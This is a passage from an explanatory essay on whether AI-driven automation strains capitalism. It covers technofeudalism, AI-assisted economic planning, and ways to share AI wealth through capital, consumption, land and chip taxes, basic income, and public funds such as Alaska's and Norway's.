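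Mason's use of Marx is open to doubt. He concedes that Marx abandoned the idea while writing *Capital*. *Marx against Marx* argues that the Fragment is mainly about machinery, treats labour and value too narrowly, and is inconsistent with the rest of Marx's thought. Mason also says that Marx imagined machines that cost nothing to make, but in the passage about breakdown, Marx claims only that the power of machines is out of all proportion to the labour used to make them.

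The economics can also lead to a different conclusion. Mason credits the economist Paul Romer with the insight that many people can share one idea. But in Romer's 1990 model of growth, companies pay for research because they can charge more than a copy costs to make. If they couldn't, somebody else would have to pay for the research. Free information can also make other things more profitable. Anyone can copy the Linux operating system, yet IBM paid $34 billion in 2019 for Red Hat, which sells support for it.

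AI only partly fits Mason's theory. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but every answer it produces uses chips and electricity. If models became free, the owners of chips, power stations and robots could still charge people to use them.

### Has rent replaced profit?

The economist Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that capitalism has already given way to something worse. A capitalist makes a profit by producing something and selling it in a market, whereas companies such as Amazon and Apple own the place where others do business and charge them for access. Varoufakis calls this income cloud rent and compares it to what a feudal lord took from the people who worked his land.

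Suppose a manufacturer makes a lamp for $25 and sells it for $50 on a platform that charges $20 in fees. The manufacturer keeps $5, and the platform gets four times as much without making the lamp. The platform also decides which lamps shoppers see first, so the manufacturer can't easily leave. Varoufakis argues that ordinary companies have become the platforms' vassals, and that users do unpaid work for the platforms whenever they post a review or a photo.

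In a 2022 article for *New Left Review*, the technology writer Evgeny Morozov rejected the argument that capitalism has given way to a system based on rent. He pointed out that the big technology companies spend heavily on research and equipment and compete fiercely with each other, as capitalists do. Landlords and monopolists have also collected rent throughout the history of capitalism, so high rents alone don't show that it has ended.

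Morozov's objection applies even more clearly to AI developers, which have committed huge sums to computing and cut their prices. A lord with secure rents wouldn't need to do either. Varoufakis's theory would fit better if one company controlled the AI agents that do people's shopping, because it could charge every seller for access to customers.

Other writers use "feudal" more loosely. spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026) compares technology companies to the barons who confronted King John. It also says that several of these companies are each worth more than Italy or Canada, but this compares a company's total market value with a country's annual output.

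The Critic's version, "digital feudalism", describes a future society in which people can get what they need only through their relationship with the owners of the machines. This is a real danger if wages disappear, but the comparison with feudalism may understate it. Lords needed their serfs to work the land, which gave the serfs some bargaining power that people in a fully automated economy would lack, because its owners wouldn't need their labor.

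### Could AI plan an economy?

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist state couldn't plan its economy rationally. Suppose planners have to choose between copper and aluminium for a power line. Engineers can tell them both metals would work, but the better choice depends on what else people could do with each. Market prices reflect those alternatives. If the state owns all the copper and aluminium, nobody trades them, and the planners have no prices to compare.

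The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves by trial and error. They would raise the price of copper, for example, if it ran short and lower it if it piled up. They would tell factory managers to treat these prices as given and choose the cheapest way to produce. In an essay published in 1967, Lange added that a computer could solve the whole set of equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a pre-electronic calculating device.

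Lange's confidence about the arithmetic now looks justified. Solving a million linear equations takes roughly a billion billion steps, and the fastest supercomputers can do about that many in a second. Real planning problems are more complicated, but computing speed is no longer the main obstacle.

Friedrich Hayek had already made a different objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which was that an economy depends heavily on knowledge of particular times and places that nobody could gather in one office. A shipper, for example, knows which vessel is about to sail half empty. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of users use less without knowing why the price rose.

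Two Chinese public figures have argued that AI could make economic planning work. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that planning would play a growing role over the next 30 years, because companies and governments would have enough data to see the market's invisible hand at work. Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote in the *Washington Post* in 2018 that AI could allocate resources using data and feedback, and that a planned economy might finally succeed. Feng also feared that privately owned AI would let a few owners control almost everything.

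The data would be better than what Soviet planners had. Machines can report faults and stock levels in real time, and an AI assistant could ask each household what it wants. But much of Alibaba's data comes from people spending their own money at market prices. Planners could use a survey to learn that people would like a bigger kitchen, but it would be harder to learn whether they would give up a holiday for it. Also, no database contains demand for products that nobody has invented yet.

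Supporters of planning point out that big companies already do a lot of it. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that Walmart runs its supply chain much as a planner would. But Walmart buys and sells at prices set by outside competition, and it would lose customers if it planned badly. A planner for the whole economy would have no outside prices and no competitors.

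Planners also need people to give them accurate information. Soviet factory managers often understated what they could produce, because a manager who admitted that a factory could make 100 tractors would get a target of 100. Honest AI managers could remove much of this problem, but the officials who chose and instructed them might still protect their favourite projects. Computers also can't settle whether a country should build hospitals or rockets, because that depends on what people want and whose wishes count most.

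Full automation would also weaken the case for markets because prices reflect only the wants of people who have money. If most people lost their wages and received nothing in return, a billionaire's wish for another yacht would affect what factories made, but a poor person's need for dental care would not. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of markets in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They suggest that advanced AI might remove the computing limit on economic planning, and imagine AI tools that present policy options for citizens to debate and vote on. But paying every citizen a dividend would also let poor people influence prices, without giving planners control of the whole economy.

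### Is capitalism the problem?

O'Neill and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible. Hinton expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, making a few people much richer and most people poorer. He says, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system."

Hinton has a point, because the same robots could enrich one family or a whole country, depending on who owned them. But changing the owners wouldn't protect wages. If a machine could do a job for $2 an hour, a workers' cooperative that paid its members $50 an hour would struggle to compete too. The members would be better off only if they also owned the machines or otherwise shared the income from them.

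O'Neill and colleagues are post-growth economists, who think wealthy countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal and aim instead to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits. They argue that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth will pursue growth too, perhaps at humanity's expense. They would cap the energy and materials that AI can use, and turn the leading developers into collectively owned non-profits or bring their work under public control.

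Their most direct claim is weak, since developers don't train models to maximise GDP. Their argument about incentives is more convincing. A company that races its competitors for profit has a reason to cut corners on safety, and cheaper AI can increase total energy use if it leads people to use much more AI.

They also point out that people could lose satisfying work as well as pay. They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs estimated in 2013 to be easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying. With estimates from 2023, that pattern weakens or reverses, because AI now threatens work such as teaching and therapy.

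Replacing capitalism might not slow the race to build AI. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it pursued economic growth and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons to compete with the United States. Governments that owned their AI developers would still have military reasons to rush.

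## What could keep income and power widely shared?

If one family owned all the robots in a town of 1,000 people, and the robots earned $50 million a year, the town could tax 60% of that income and pay every resident $30,000 a year. Or it could take 60% of the robots and give each resident an equal, permanent share, which would pay the same amount. The residents would be equally well off, but under the tax the family would still decide what the robots make and whether to move them elsewhere. The family would also gain $500,000 a year for every percentage point it persuaded the town to cut from the tax.

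Growiec and colleagues find the same difference in their model. If the government taxes capital and pays everyone a basic income, incomes become more equal but ownership doesn't change. "Universal basic capital", which gives everyone a claim on productive assets, makes both incomes and ownership more equal. Growiec and colleagues also suspect that owners who keep their capital would try to hide it, move it abroad, or lobby for payments that grow more slowly than profits.

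However, sharing ownership doesn't automatically share control. If the residents' shares carried no votes, or the mayor appointed someone to cast them, the residents would own most of the robots but have no say in how they are used. Neither arrangement would prevent a coup, so separate safeguards would be needed for that.

### Taxing capital

A progressive capital tax takes a larger fraction of larger fortunes, or of the income from them. Trammell and Patel think the tax has to be progressive to stop ownership from becoming more concentrated, because under a flat tax the owners who save the most would still gain a growing share of capital.

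Under full automation, such a tax would slow growth more than it does now, because accumulating machines would be enough to drive growth. In the earlier example of an automated economy, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and loses 10 cents to wear, so the economy grows by 15% a year if owners reinvest half their income. If the government takes a fifth of the owners' income and gives it to people who spend it all, and owners still reinvest half of what they keep, reinvestment falls to 40% of output and growth falls to 10%. After 30 years, the economy is 17 times its original size instead of 66 times. People without capital are still much better off, since they get a fifth of the smaller economy instead of nothing.

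Owners can also respond by investing elsewhere. Suppose an investor has $1 million of capital in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing factories alone but puts all the returns from both countries into the low-tax one. At a yearly return of *r*, the investor's total after *t* years is 2(1 + *r*)^*t* million dollars, of which $1 million is still in the high-tax country. The low-tax country holds twice as much once the total reaches $3 million, which takes:

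*t* = ln(1.5)/ln(1 + *r*)

| Yearly return | Time until the low-tax country holds twice as much |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years |
| 10% | 4.3 years |
| 30% | 1.5 years |
| 100% | 7 months |

Rapid depreciation has the same effect as high returns. Suppose the investor's total never grows, but machines lose 30% of their value each year, as AI chips do in the study that Trammell and Patel cite. If the investor buys every replacement in the low-tax country, that country holds twice as much after about 14 months. Robot factories also wouldn't need local workers, so they could be built almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

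Governments can cooperate to stop capital from moving abroad to avoid taxes. In 2010 the United States threatened a 30% tax on payments from the US to foreign banks that hid American customers, which got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy. Trammell and Patel worry that such threats will stop working, because a tax haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. A tax on a company's sales in a country would be harder to escape than a tax on its machines there, because customers are less likely to move.

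### Taxing spending, inheritances, land and chips

**Consumption.** A steady sales tax doesn't reduce the return on saving, but a tax on capital income does. Suppose $100 can grow to $110 in a year. With a 25% sales tax, that money buys $80 of goods now or $88 next year, so the return is still 10%. A 50% tax on capital income would cut it to 5%. Partly for this reason, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Growiec and colleagues summarise, give consumption taxes the main role while labour's share of income is falling.

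The drawback of a consumption tax is that very rich people spend little of their income. At a 25% rate, an owner who earns $1 billion and buys $20 million of goods would pay $5 million, or 0.5% of that income, while someone who spends a whole income of $40,000, including the tax, would pay 20%. Governments could tax big spenders at higher rates, but owners might postpone their spending until a friendlier government cut the rate, and their fortunes and shareholder votes would keep growing in the meantime. Korinek and Lockwood also think governments would have to tax capital directly if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

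**Inheritance.** Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, perhaps with a grant for every baby. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other capital taxes do. But it would do little to slow a fast-growing fortune. A 50% tax every 50 years would reduce growth from 12% a year to about 10.5%. The tax would also miss foundations, which can last indefinitely, and owners who live for a very long time.

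**Land and natural resources.** Owners can't move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce its supply. But a government can't collect more than the land earns, because then nobody would want to own it. If natural resources earn 5% of American income, as they do worldwide, taxing away all of that income would raise enough to pay each American about $4,900 a year. Taxing urban land would raise more, although assessors would have to separate the land's value from the value of the buildings on it.

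Growiec and colleagues expect that a tax on the tokens AI models process would reduce inequality only briefly, because income in their model shifts from AI software to chips and robots. Taxing that equipment would work for longer. They discuss a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the production of chips and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Companies would find this harder to evade than an ordinary tax because they would have to pay before building anything.

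### How much basic income could an AI tax pay for?

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, without conditions. Paying $12,000 a year to about 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion, or roughly 12% of national income. Growiec and colleagues report that people in trials generally had better well-being and worked only slightly less, but no country has adopted a permanent basic income. A fixed payment would also soon fall behind other incomes in a fast-growing economy. If average income grew by 10% a year, a payment that began at a fifth of average income would be worth 3% of it after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues would therefore tie the payment to capital income.

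*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, estimates how much revenue a tax on AI could raise. Its model divides people into low-skill workers, high-skill workers and entrepreneurs, and treats AI as a separate kind of capital. Using American data, the paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.89 between AI and the combination of skilled workers and their equipment, which means that AI complements that combination. The model therefore describes AI that helps skilled workers, not full automation.

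If a government keeps raising the tax on AI capital income, investment eventually shrinks so much that revenue falls. In this model, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 92%. The peak is so high because owners deduct depreciation before they pay the tax. The table shows the long-run results of three policies, compared with the initial economy. Welfare is the permanent change in consumption that would leave people as well off as the policy does.

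| | 92% AI tax | 92% AI tax, and AI costs half as much | $12,000 basic income, and AI costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tax rate | 92% | 92% | 84% |
| Consumption tax rate | 6.4% | 6.4% | 28% |
| Payment per person, as a share of average worker income | 3.4% | 3.7% | 20% |
| Output | −1.8% | −0.9% | −5.2% |
| Welfare of low-skill workers | +0.4% | +1.1% | +3.7% |
| Welfare of high-skill workers | −2.2% | −0.4% | −4.6% |
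| Welfare of entrepreneurs | −0.7% | −0.7% | −8.2% |

Government payments start at 2.9% of average worker income, and raising the AI tax from 27% to 92% adds only half a percentage point, because the American stock of AI capital, worth $625 billion in 2024, is too small to support large payments. The government has to more than quadruple the consumption tax to pay for the basic income. The programme also costs slightly more than the table shows, because halving the price of AI would have raised output by 1% if taxes hadn't changed.

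This is good evidence that taxing AI can't pay for a large basic income soon, but poor evidence about full automation, because the taxable income from machines would then be enormous. Growiec and colleagues do consider full automation, but their model predicts whether a policy raises or lowers inequality, not by how much.

### Alaska, Norway and public ownership of AI

Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which now holds more than $100,000 per resident. The fund has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. Nobody can sell their claims to future dividends, so rich people can't buy them from poor people. Growiec and colleagues consider this restriction essential for universal basic capital. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend didn't reduce overall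 employment but increased part-time work.

But Alaskans don't control their fund directly. Politicians decide each year how much to pay out and how much to spend on public services, so the dividend fell from $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, to $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto.

Norway's fund pays no dividend to individuals. The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund's value each year, mostly on ordinary public services. The fund invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any one company. Norwegians therefore share the profits of thousands of companies but control hardly any of them.

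Both funds began with oil that already belonged to the public and couldn't move. Cameron (2026) argues in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies are too different from oil companies for the comparison to work. That is a fair objection to treating an AI company's shares like oil royalties, since engineers can leave and companies can build new data centres elsewhere, but it is less convincing against public funds in general. Norway's fund buys most of its shares on the stock market, and any government could buy AI shares the same way, using tax revenue.

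In June 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take the shares instead. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock. A seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would have to confirm them.

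The table compares that fund with some smaller and larger sums, assuming that each pays out 5% a year.

| | Total value | Value per American | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the Anthropic founders' shares | $112 billion | $330 | $16 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $118 billion | $350 | $17 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $1,030 |
| A fund that could pay $12,000 each | $82 trillion | $240,000 | $12,000 |

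Even owning half of the largest AI companies would replace only a small part of people's wages at current prices. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already holds more per person than the last row requires, but it took decades to build and serves fewer than 6 million people.

### Better investments and more competition

Governments could also help small savers earn the same returns as large investors. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely, with stronger deposit insurance, and making it easier for fast-growing companies to sell shares to the public. Taxpayers would bear some of the losses through the insurance.

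In 2025 Congress created "Trump accounts", which give $1,000 to each American child born between 2025 and 2028 and invest it in index funds. At a 12% annual return, the $1,000 would grow to about $7,700 by the child's 18th birthday. Without such grants, access to better investments is worth little to people who have no wealth to invest. Trammell and Patel would also consider making very rich people spend a minimum fraction of their wealth each year. That would stop the fortunes of the most determined savers from outgrowing everyone else's, but it would work much like a 100% tax on saving above a limit.

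Competition law can spread the gains from AI mainly by lowering prices. Regulators can block mergers, make a dominant company serve its rivals on fair terms, or break it up. If AI becomes cheaper as a result, everyone who buys it gains, although companies would duplicate some training. A break-up would also reduce the power of the executives who ran the original company, but it wouldn't spread ownership. Rockefeller, for example, kept his shares after the Standard Oil ruling. Sanders's bill combines a break-up with public ownership. It would make large companies separate their AI businesses from the rest, so that the public gets its stake in the AI part.

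### What governments and companies have offered

Plans to share AI wealth were still mostly proposals in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes the three major frontier AI bills in Congress. The bills' main provisions would create a regulator, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. These safety measures wouldn't change who owns the AI companies.

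Public ownership has some support in both major US parties. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that President Trump planned to discuss giving Americans equity in AI companies. His administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but no legal mechanism existed for the AI plan. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that leading AI companies each hand over 5% of their equity. In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026).

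OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) sets out ideas for sharing prosperity. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, they include a public wealth fund that would cover every citizen, even those who own no investments. The Decoder reports that the company also proposed taxing AI earnings and raising capital gains tax (the tax on profits from selling assets) for top earners.

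Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends different measures for different levels of unemployment. At about 5%, the government would let existing capital accounts hold stakes in AI companies and would insure workers against falls in pay. At 10%, it would expand unemployment benefits. At unprecedented levels, it might need a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or some way of sharing equity. Amodei's essay of the same name suggests funding a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax.

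The money AI companies have promised so far is small by comparison. Anthropic committed $350 million to policy research and a fellowship programme, which is about two days' revenue at its third-quarter rate. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation committed $250 million amid worries about concentrated wealth. That is 0.15% of the foundation's $167 billion stake in OpenAI. The Anthropic founders' giving pledges are far larger, but the founders will choose who benefits and keep control of the company.

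Some American states have gone further in taxing high incomes. Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). California's voters extended a tax on high incomes but rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, by 52.8% to 47.2%. They also narrowly approved a ban on future taxes on financial assets, which only another ballot measure can undo.

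Proposition 40, California's proposed wealth tax, would have raised $100 billion, according to the union behind it. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, less than 0.4% of that amount, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Opponents also argued, among other things, that billionaires would leave and take their income tax payments with them. The defeat is a reason for caution about a July survey in which 69% of Americans supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*), because respondents had not yet seen a campaign against the idea.

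### Reasons to wait

Redistributing early makes later payments smaller if growth depends on reinvestment. In the example with a 20% tax, suppose output starts at $100 billion a year. A tax that begins at once pays out about $350 billion in year 30, while one that begins ten years later pays out about $540 billion that year. But with the delay, people without capital get nothing for the first decade, and those who have already lost their wages couldn't wait that long.

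A country that acts alone also risks losing the industry it wants to tax. Critics of Sanders's bill quoted in The Center Square say it would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them offshore. A 50% levy on stock would make investors wary of the next large AI company, even if the government promised never to repeat the levy. Buying a small stake at the market price would carry much less of this risk, but the government would have to pay for it.

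Public ownership could also concentrate power in the state. If the government owned half of a company, a safety rule that reduced the company's value by $10 billion would cost the public fund $5 billion, so officials would have a reason not to impose it. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises this conflict even for a 5% stake. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government as a shareholder to protect them from regulation and Chinese competition. A president who won control of Sanders's commission would gain great influence over the whole industry. A limit like Norway's would reduce that danger but leave the companies' present controllers in charge.

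The last reason to wait is that the problem may never arise. Labour could keep a large share of income if some important work always needs people, and AI companies could turn out to be bad investments. Governments can allow for this by passing a tax now that takes effect only if labour's share falls below a set level. Unemployment alone would be a poor trigger, because people can keep their jobs while their pay falls behind. Anthropic's framework recommends watching wages and the labour share as well. But the owners would have years to campaign for repeal before the tax began.

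A government could give people shares in AI companies early, without having to forecast whether profits will replace wages. Korinek and Lockwood describe widely held AI shares as a form of insurance, since the dividends would rise if that happened and stay small if it didn't. The shares would also be much cheaper for the government to buy beforehand, unless investors already expected the shift.
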